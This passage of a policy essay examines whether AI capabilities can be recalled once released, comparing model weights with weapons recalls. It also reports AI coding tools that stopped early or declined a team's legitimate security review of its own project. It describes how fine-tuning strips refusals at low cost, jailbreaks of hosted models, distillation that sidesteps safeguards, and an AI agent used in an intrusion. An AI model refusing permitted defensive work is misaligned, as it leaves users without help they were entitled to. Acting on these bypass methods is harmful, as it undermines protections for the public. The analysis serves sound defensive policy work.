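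The withheld part is itself a file that someone could steal, although a smaller file that few people hold is easier to guard. If it leaked, people who had the published model might be able to reattach it, and the developer would face the same recall problem.

El Feghali and Patel (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, propose publishing a model's weights but withholding a key that describes how to rearrange a small share of them. The rearranged model has additional abilities. In models of 180 million and 650 million parameters, these included a new language and private facts that the public version did not reveal. El Feghali and Patel report that the method resists fine-tuning and partial leaks of the key. But every downloaded copy contains the additional abilities. An army can change the code on a bomb, but if the whole key leaks, the developer cannot change the lock on copies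 already downloaded.

### Weights that run only on approved hardware

Encrypting the whole file comes closer to the coded locks on nuclear weapons, because the weights are useless without something the holder lacks. *Tessera* (2026) describes one design:

1. The manufacturer gives each device two matching keys. One is public, and the other is burned into the chip, where only a sealed area can use it.
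2. The developer encrypts the weights with a new random key.
3. It then encrypts that random key with the public key of one device and sends both to the customer.
4. The chip decrypts the weights as it runs the model and keeps the rest of the computer from reading them.

A customer who copies the file to another computer gets nothing usable, because that computer cannot recover the random key.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two more ways to tie a model to a chip. A model could depend on tiny physical differences unique to each chip, or a manufacturer could build the weights permanently into the circuits. The second would make the model a physical object that a supplier can count, like a missile.

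Encryption that relies on software alone gives less protection. *CryptoTensors* (2025) proposes an encrypted file format that needs no special hardware. But if the weights are decrypted in a computer's ordinary memory, a skilled owner of that computer may be able to copy them.

It is unclear how soon developers could use such locks widely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that existing hardware can protect weights, without chips built for the purpose. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls a related method, which encrypts individual parameters, early-stage and technically demanding. Security also depends heavily on who has the machine. A cloud company is unlikely to attack its own chips because it has a reputation to protect, but a hostile government could take a chip apart in a laboratory.

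Encrypting the weights would help with a recall if permission to run the model also expired, because the developer could then refuse to renew it. But customers could not freely inspect or retrain the model, and being able to do so is one of the main reasons people want open weights. The model would be closer to a hosted model running on the customer's premises than to an open one. The protection would also fail permanently if anyone extracted the decrypted weights from a single device and published them.

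### Testing for misuse before release

OpenAI instead assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released in August 2025. Before the release, its researchers trained copies of the model for misuse to find out what attackers could do with it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this work.

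Researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train the model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals down to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version, with web access, to be as good as possible at biology, and another to be as good as possible at hacking.

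The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3, a hosted OpenAI model, by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. In outside tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model, with web access.

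Training the model for cyberattacks barely improved its performance. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. No version completed a simulated network attack without hints.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" level of risk, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, that level means a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI then published the weights.

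The study also suggests that weak filtering may do little. OpenAI had roughly halved the text in several of the model's biology datasets, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the text on a broad subject leaves far more to learn from than removing nearly every document on a narrow one.

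Misuse testing gives a developer better evidence than counting refusals, because it measures what attackers could get from the model's weights. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports an Anthropic analysis which found that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cost about $1,200 once the weights were out. A serious attacker can afford that, so how often the published model refuses hardly matters to them.

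A test before release covers only the methods and data available at the time, but attackers can keep the weights for years while both improve. Wallace and colleagues concede that they may have missed some of the model's potential, for instance because they did not restore the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. They had more expertise than most attackers, so their result was reasonable evidence for a decision in August 2025, but it is weaker evidence about what someone could do with the same weights in 2030.

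They also identify a problem with comparing a new model only with those already public. If each release is slightly more capable than the last, every one can pass while the total risk grows. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit, which OpenAI's "High" level was meant to provide.

### Unlimited attempts on unlimited copies

A modern nuclear lock disables the weapon after too many wrong codes, and a thief who ruins a missile while working on its lock has lost the missile. But someone attacking a model works on a copy. If an attempt damages the copy, the attacker can delete it and start again without any guard or inspector noticing, so even a method that rarely works is likely to succeed eventually. Repetition doesn't help an attack that can't work, so a sound encryption scheme could survive any number of guesses, but no safeguard that relies on training has come close to that standard.

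A successful break also spreads more easily with models than with missiles. A thief who defeats the lock on a missile can teach others how, but they still need missiles of their own. Someone who strips the safeguards from a model can publish the altered version, and the people who download it need no skill. The Irish Times reported that the creator of one tool for removing safeguards told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total.

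A missing ability is harder for an attacker to get around than a locked one. A locked ability is still in every copy of the model, and the attacker only has to find a way to reach it. If the ability is missing, the attacker has to supply the knowledge, much as a thief who breaks into a research reactor converted to low-enriched fuel still has to find uranium suitable for a bomb. A small group may not have the data or expertise. But a government laboratory might, and if it trained the ability into the model and the new weights leaked, anyone could download them.

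## Fine-tuning access and distillation: what customers keep

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers gives attackers no copy to work on, but its customers still keep some of what they pay for. They keep the model's answers, and a rival company can train its own model on those answers to gain some of the original's abilities without seeing its weights. Customers who pay for fine-tuning can use a modified model, and some services let them download it.

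### Between a chat window and a download

What a provider can take back depends mostly on where the model is:

| Access | What the provider can see | What it can revoke | What the customer still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to a hosted model | questions and answers | all further use | the answers |
| Fine-tuning, changed model stays with the provider | training data, questions and answers | all further use, including the changed model | the answers and its own training data |
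| Fine-tuning, customer downloads the result | training data, up to the download | further training | a working model |
| Full download of the weights | nothing | nothing | the model and anything made from it |

In practice, a provider sees somewhat less than the table suggests, because some business customers have agreements that it will not retain their data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists abuse of such agreements among the ways state-linked researchers have got round the company's controls.

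OpenAI's fine-tuning service is an example of the second row. A customer uploads examples, OpenAI trains a changed version of its model, and the customer pays to send requests to that version but never receives its weights. In May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was closing the self-serve version of this service. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May. In July, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access too. On 6 January 2027, OpenAI will stop accepting new jobs from everyone else.

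Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will have about a week to use the result. OpenAI announced the date only three months ahead, although its policy promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. It did not cite safety as the reason, and it says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for longer. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed 23 October 2026 as the retirement date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

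In a forum thread titled *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether he had "wasted money and compute" on a model he was about to lose. He probably had, but he would keep his training examples and could use them to fine-tune an open-weight model. OpenAI can take back the fine-tuned model completely, but it cannot stop the customer from making something similar elsewhere.

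The American company Thinking Machines sells the kind of access in the third row. Its Tinker service, launched in October 2025, fine-tunes open-weight models and lets customers download the result. The download is a fairly small file of adjustments that works only with the original model, but anyone can download that model, so the customer needs nothing more from Thinking Machines. The company can refuse a training job if it sees something wrong with the data, but once the customer has the file, Thinking Machines has no more control over its use than any publisher of weights has.

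Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) treats monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders as stages a developer can go through before publishing weights. It concedes that each wider stage gives more people the chance to misuse the model.

### Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards

Customers who can fine-tune a model can also change whether it refuses requests. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20 in fees, and it then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened its refusals, though less.

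Providers now screen customers' training data, but Murphy, Bowen and colleagues reported in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still complied with requests for help with weapons and cyberattacks after fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found a side effect that a filter for dangerous topics would probably miss. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Afterwards, it gave hostile or harmful answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

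These results are a reason to test the fine-tuned model as well as the training data, and a provider that hosts the model can run such tests. If it finds that a customer's model has lost its safeguards, it can delete the only copy.

### Ability that leaves in the answers

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, does not require a fine-tuning service. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the original, more exact technique trained the student model to match the probabilities the teacher model gave to each possible output. Providers of hosted models do not reveal those probabilities, so distillers now work from text. They particularly want the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer, so several providers hide or summarise it.

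Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and many also learn from their competitors' models. According to Lambert's *The distillation panic* (Interconnects), Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. The big American services generally forbid customers to use the output to build competing models, but Lambert writes that providers had mostly not enforced this.

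In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run large networks of accounts. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses and other account data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. None of the three had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

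By September Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies. It gave these counts:

| Company | February account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
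| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's Claude conversations from data vendors. All these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot also passed its own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. It relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. As a result, Anthropic received confidential code and working passwords from people who thought they were using a Chinese model, and those people cannot recall that information either.

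### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, White House adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the government had information that the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He also alleged that Moonshot had used servers in Thailand to get round American chip controls (Park, *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). The administration accepts small-scale or authorised distillation but regards covert, industrial-scale distillation as theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

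Moonshot had denied a similar rumour the day before. According to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, told reporters that K3's performance came from original architecture and that the model did not copy existing ones. The company had not responded to Kratsios himself when Park wrote, but one employee, Randy Xian, joked on X that since Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, Moonshot must have trained a leading model "in JUST 15 DAYS" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

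Xian left out Fable's first release on 9 June, when it was available for three days before the government order. Counting those days, Moonshot could have had about 18 days of access before it announced K3. That is far too short to train such a large model from scratch, but Moonshot could still have used answers collected in that time in the last stages of training.

Anthropic's September account describes large-scale distillation by Moonshot, but mainly from Claude Opus models. It mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or a Mythos-class model, and it attributes the attempt on Fable to Zhipu. Kratsios therefore seems to have been right that Moonshot distilled Claude, but there is still no public evidence for his specific claim about Fable.

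China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The denial is hard to believe if Anthropic's account data are even roughly right. Shen reports that several AI experts called the American accusation "political" or "reckless" in posts on X and said that a model's output is not copyrighted. If they are right about copyright, distillers may have broken a contract, or committed fraud with false accounts and stolen cards, without stealing intellectual property.

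### How much does distillation explain?

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubted that K3's performance "can be explained away by distillation", Uren reports. Ball has criticised open-weight models for reducing the return on developing leading models, and OpenAI would benefit if people believed that its Chinese rivals merely copied. His doubt therefore deserves more weight than the same remark from Moonshot.

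Lambert's doubts are more technical. His *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* places most of the benefit in an early stage, when a developer trains a model on example answers to give it basic habits of reasoning. He puts the usual number of examples at about a million. Much of a leading model's ability now comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and training rewards the attempts that succeed. A developer has to generate those attempts with its own model, so a rival's answers cannot replace them. He also thinks that, given K3's timeline, Fable probably had no effect on K3.

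Beren (2026), a developer who distils for his own company, Zyphra, gives a similar account in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*. He says distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, while the large gains come from reinforcement learning. He suspects that Chinese companies could get comparable data from human experts but prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and less trouble.

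Lambert judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges in the February account negligible, but took the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that the two companies had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. A comparable training set for Ai2's Olmo 3 had 20 billion. On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain roughly 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Lambert acknowledges that quantity is a crude measure, because answers from a strong teacher model sometimes make the student worse. But he wrote both assessments before Anthropic published the much larger September figures, and his confidence rested partly on the samples being small. He also has a stake, since Ai2 trains its models partly on other companies' output and a crackdown could hurt Ai2.

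Anthropic reports that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could help someone achieve dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contained little about either subject, because better general reasoning helps with most tasks. Anthropic says Claude's safeguards did not carry over to the distilled model. This is the most worrying claim in the dispute, but Anthropic has not published enough detail for outsiders to check it.

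Both sides could be right about most of this, since distillation can save a capable company months of work and still explain only a small part of its final model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes training on rivals' output as a way for companies with less computing power to catch up rather than overtake. How much of K3 is Moonshot's own work matters a good deal for trade policy but less for a recall, because a company that catches up has the capability either way.

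### What customer checks can stop

Anthropic's checks serve much the same purpose as end-use monitoring of exported arms, but with an important advantage. A provider can see how customers use the model by reading their requests as they arrive. A single request from a distiller may look harmless, but the intent is fairly clear when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

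Identity checks are the weaker part. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it suspects resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who fail. But resellers also use stolen keys, the secret codes that identify a legitimate customer's software to the provider. In a separate criminal case, an attacker used one company's stolen key for roughly three weeks. SenseTime avoided such checks for part of its data by buying transcripts that others had already obtained.

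Closing accounts one at a time does not achieve much. The February figures average about 670 exchanges per account, so a company could collect the million examples Lambert describes with about 1,500 accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 at once. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all of them together. That should work better, but Lambert thinks stopping distillation completely is almost impossible and limiting chip sales would have far more effect.

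The checks also affect only future use. Anthropic discovered MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training the model it meant to improve. Even with about as early a warning as a provider can hope for, Anthropic could only cut off further answers. It could not retrieve those MiniMax had saved, or inspect MiniMax's computers to see what it had trained on those answers. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

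If a company has already published the new model's weights, later sanctions do not affect the copies. The investor Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, expects that a complete end to distillation would set Chinese developers back only temporarily, with independent companies hit hardest. He has also suggested that some distillation may help American companies, because rivals who depend on it may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead.

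A provider can do more by controlling what the answers contain. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes saved transcripts less useful for training. Zhipu also gave up trying to distil hacking ability from Fable because of Fable's stronger safeguards. It then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because its staff thought their safeguards were weaker. A safeguard on one model protects an ability only if other models with the same ability have similarly strong safeguards.

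The surest protection against distillation is to limit who can use the model. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it offers only to selected partners. It could have missed some, but a distiller is much easier to detect among a small group of known customers than among the users of a public service. Limiting access also means that everyone else goes without the model. Lambert doubts that any leading company would stop selling general access to its models, because too much of its business depends on it.

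Open-weight models may eventually make these checks less important, because developers can train other models on their outputs too. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling, according to Fortune's *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Anyone with enough hardware can do the same locally, where no provider can see the requests or close the account.

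## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A company that has saved a model's answers is in much the same position as an Afghan commander who kept his Stinger, since neither needs the supplier's permission any more. Anthropic's customers still needed permission in June 2026, and they lost Fable 5 in an evening. The seven questions about holders, copying and dependence help to explain the difference:

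| Case | How many holders? | Known? | Wanted to keep it? | Could copy it? | Did it decay? | Needed the supplier? | Could replace it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stingers in Afghanistan | many | partly | most did at first | no | slowly | for batteries | with cheaper missiles | perhaps a third of the leftovers bought by 1996 |
| Australian guns, 1996 | very many | partly | some did | no | hardly | no | not self-loading guns | a fifth to a third of all guns |
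| American arms left in Afghanistan | the Taliban, then arms dealers | at first | yes | no | aircraft did | for some parts | partly | no known returns |
| Iran's F-14s | one | yes | yes | some parts | yes | for parts | not easily | about 10 could still fly after 47 years |
| Soviet warheads in Ukraine | one | yes | not at the price offered | no | in 10–15 years | for upkeep | no | all returned |
| Liberator pistol files | roughly 100,000 | no | many did | yes | no | no | yes | never left the internet |
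| Claude Fable 5 | hundreds of millions of users | not by nationality | yes | only its answers | no | completely | partly | off for everyone within hours |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 weights | unknown | no | many did | yes | no | no | yes | copies still easy to find |
| Abilities locked by safeguards in weights | unknown | no | attackers did | yes | no | no | from other models | attackers undo the safeguards |
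| Claude answers saved for distillation | at least seven companies | behind false accounts | yes | yes | no | only for new answers | partly | accounts closed, answers kept |

Only two of these attempts worked completely. Ukraine returned every warhead, and Anthropic cut off every user of Fable 5. Ten cases are too few for statistics, and the possible causes tend to occur together. For example, holders can usually copy a digital file, the file hardly wears out, and nobody has a list of who holds it. A case that fits an explanation badly is therefore more informative than a count of the cases that fit it.

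### Three explanations and their worst cases

The best single explanation is that a recall works when the supplier keeps something the holder needs. Fable's customers needed Anthropic's servers. Ukraine would have needed its own nuclear industry to keep the warheads working without Russia. Iran's F-14s fit this explanation worst, because Iran flew them for decades even though the United States withheld spare parts. One could say that Iran did not need American parts because it could strip, smuggle or copy them. But any failed recall can be explained away like this unless someone can tell in advance how much the holder depends on the supplier. A practical test is to ask how long the holder could carry on after a cutoff and who else could supply the missing part. Fable's customers could not carry on at all, while Iran started with ten years of spares.

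Another explanation is that recalls work when the holders are few, known and willing. Fable fits this explanation worst. It had an enormous number of users, Anthropic could not tell which of them were foreign, and presumably most wanted to keep it. Anthropic was the only holder of the weights, and a willing one, but the users still lost something they had been able to do that morning, which is what a recall is meant to achieve.

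Holders' willingness to give up a capability seems to matter more than how many holders there are. The Taliban were a single known holder in August 2021 and refused to return anything, while thousands of laboratories destroyed their flu samples in 2005 because they had no use for them. A supplier can also make a holder willing by offering compensation, as Russia and the United States did when they gave Ukraine fuel, debt relief and money.

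A recall can also fail when holders cannot copy the thing. The American arms in Afghanistan are the clearest counterexample, since the Taliban could not copy a helicopter and still gave none back. It is more accurate to say that nobody can recall something holders can copy. This is true of all ten cases except the flu recall, which worked even though any of those laboratories could have grown more of the virus. Copying matters mostly because it makes a partial recall almost worthless.

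These explanations work better together. A supplier that keeps control of something essential can recall the capability even if holders object. Otherwise it needs their consent, and if they can copy the capability, practically all of them must agree.

### Where the comparison with weapons breaks down

Model weights are harder to recall than missiles because copies cost almost nothing and do not wear out. Built-in locks are also less reliable on models. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers could bypass the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested by modifying the models.

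However, two differences might make surviving copies less dangerous. A large model needs costly hardware, and better models soon overtake it.

The hardware needed for a given AI capability keeps shrinking. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that computing power alone is an increasingly poor guide to how risky a model is. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, points out that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a small bomb needed less and less uranium. Governments could guard enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

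Toner also has the best answer to the point about old models. She distinguishes policies aimed at the best current model from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox. If a government wants to know which country leads in AI, an old model hardly matters. But if a model released in 2026 could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, it could still do so in 2036, and human bodies would be just as vulnerable. The same distinction applies to weapons. By 2026 an F-14 had no chance against a modern fighter, but a working Stinger from the 1980s would still threaten an airliner with no defences.

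Some people argue that defenders can always use a newer model to counter an older one, for example by having it design vaccines. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. It should work best for software, where the newer model can find flaws before the older one does and owners can install the repair. But a hospital scanner that nobody updates remains vulnerable. In biology, people still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, however good the model that designed it.

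Another difference, which favours openness, is that a model can find the same flaws for the people who repair them as it finds for attackers, whereas a Stinger cannot protect an airliner from another Stinger.

### Building defences before a capability spreads

People can reduce the harm that copies of a model can do without finding the copies. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "societal adaptation" for reducing the expected harm from a capability without reducing how far it has spread.

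Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the first closed model with a dangerous capability and the first widely available one, and she wants governments to use that time. For cyberattacks, the buffer was recently four to seven months. Governments can lengthen it by modestly delaying the capability's spread or by forecasting the capability earlier. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) adds that defences depend on the time between a laboratory telling governments about a capability and malicious actors getting it. A laboratory that keeps a discovery to itself therefore leaves governments with less of the buffer to use.

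Anthropic began a large test of this idea, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. It gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable model. OpenAI's Daybreak gives security firms and researchers similar access, according to Uren. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

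Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, have been much slower. Anthropic publishes a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual flaws:

| 2026 | Flaws its models reported | Fixed, on the dashboard | Fixed, in the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 | – |
| early September | 26,153 | 421 | 202 |
| early November | 37,966 | – | 217 |

The May count of fixes comes from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the September figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck, the security company where Garrity works, stresses that the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes after the beginning of September.

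That comparison is too harsh. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the public figures leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Even for open-source software, the September dashboard listed twice as many fixes as the ledger. Many of the findings are also less urgent than they look. According to Garrity, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave only 51.3% of the same flaws those ratings. But even by the dashboard's higher count of fixes, the models reported about ten new flaws for every one that maintainers fixed between May and September.

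The main shortage is of people to check and repair the flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, paused its security work from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026) explains in *Newsletter #017* that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work in the JavaScript world. Companies that repair their own code are much faster, and used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

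A patch also protects nobody until owners install it. The number of machines visibly exposed to EternalBlue halved about every 15 months. At that rate, 72% to 83% of exposed machines would still be exposed after a buffer of four to seven months. The comparison is pessimistic because the EternalBlue figures mostly describe stragglers who had already ignored the patch. But attackers are getting faster. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. If he is right, publishing a patch can itself put owners who are slow to install it at risk.

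Defences against biological attacks will probably take longer. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and investing in vaccines that work against many viruses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests sequencing genetic material in wastewater to spot fragments that are multiplying rapidly. These measures would also help against a natural pandemic, so the money would not be wasted if an attack never came.

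*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defences, because they would have to work against every kind of weapon of mass destruction. Threats of retaliation would not deter a suicide terrorist. Toner concedes that her strategy could fail if several new threats arrive within a few years, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested".

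Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan prefer defences to restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that a system that relies on controlling access could collapse after one breakthrough that made models cheap to train, whereas defences spread across society would not all fail at once. They admit that this approach needs money and competent work from many agencies, which the US government has struggled to provide.

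The evidence from Glasswing supports them for software whose owner has plenty of staff. A few months' warning looks too short for schools, hospitals and volunteer projects unless they get a lot more help. Nobody has yet run a comparable test in biology.

### When restrictions get in the defenders' way

In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Safeguards on hosted models kept the company from using them to analyse the attack, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy", while the company's own investigators were bound by one. The company wrote this before it knew that the attacker was an agent running on OpenAI's models.

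*Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a less urgent case. A software team asked Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools to review the security of its own open-source project. One stopped early and the other tried to switch to a weaker model, so the team used Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 instead.

Both teams needed a capable model that would not refuse, but not necessarily one that anyone could download. A provider can relax the safeguards for security professionals it has checked, and Anthropic had already begun a programme to do this. But a company under attack may not have time to apply. It would also have to send the provider its attack records, including any passwords in them. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, advises companies to have a capable model installed and vetted before an incident. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on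 hosted models.

### How much evidence should it take to block a release?

Both sides of the debate over open weights accept that a release is hard to undo, but they disagree about what should follow from this. Even the industry letter against a ban, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), says that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse.

Thinking Machines favours staged release, in which a developer widens access only when the evidence supports it. The company asks whether the model is safe and whether the world around it is ready, so a model too dangerous to release today could be released once defences improve. Before releasing its model Inkling, it paid for or arranged tests by four outside organisations and fine-tuned the model to look for its most dangerous abilities. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open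 models.

Staged release works only if someone learns something between the stages. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, to the public with new safeguards. When a jailbreak led the government to restrict Fable, Anthropic could repair the safeguards and try again because it still hosted the model. If it had published the weights, it could not have done this after the jailbreak was discovered.

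The opposing view is that lost benefits count too, including the wider access to AI that the industry letter stresses. The founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, writing in dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, accepts that releasing weights is effectively irreversible but would require "extraordinary evidence" to block it. He thinks a government would need clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than just move the release to another country. By July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model had crossed that line, though he expects one to.

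Kapoor and Narayanan also require strong justification for restricting companies other than the attackers before any harm has occurred. They recall a 1995 bill, written after the Oklahoma City bombing, whose first draft would have made it a crime to put bomb-making information online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. They worry that each new technology will bring similar demands, and that governments will keep the powers they acquire.

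Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* favors waiting for a first small disaster, after which it expects the public to demand a ban. Waiting is reasonable for hacking, where early attacks would probably cause limited damage, but riskier for biology. The essay notes that the median bioterrorist attack on Wikipedia's list killed nobody, but concedes that attacks are so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there might be no small attack to serve as a warning. A ban after the first attack would also not recall the weights already in circulation, including those of the model the attacker used.

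The disagreement depends on how likely an attack is and how much a delay would reduce that risk. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that delaying a release by three months costs the public $3 billion in lost benefits, and that the model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that causes $1 trillion in damage. If testing during the delay has a 50% chance of revealing the danger, and the developer would then withhold the model, the delay prevents $5 billion of expected harm and is worth it. If the chance of an attack is 0.1%, the delay prevents only $0.5 billion of expected harm, which is less than it costs. A delay also loses most of its value if another developer is about to publish an equally capable model, or if the tests are too weak to find anything.

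Irreversibility is a good reason to wait when waiting will produce useful information, but a much weaker reason for an indefinite ban, because publishing a harmless model is irreversible too. A few weeks of testing should need little justification, and a restriction should need a stronger case the longer it lasts. The two sides may be closer on testing than on bans, because the two-part test in dri.es applies only to blocking a release, and its author supports other rules for developers.

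Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes that every sufficiently capable model, Chinese or American, would have to pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies could offer it on the American market. The government could also withdraw a model if later tests found a flaw, but for published weights the tests before release would matter far more.
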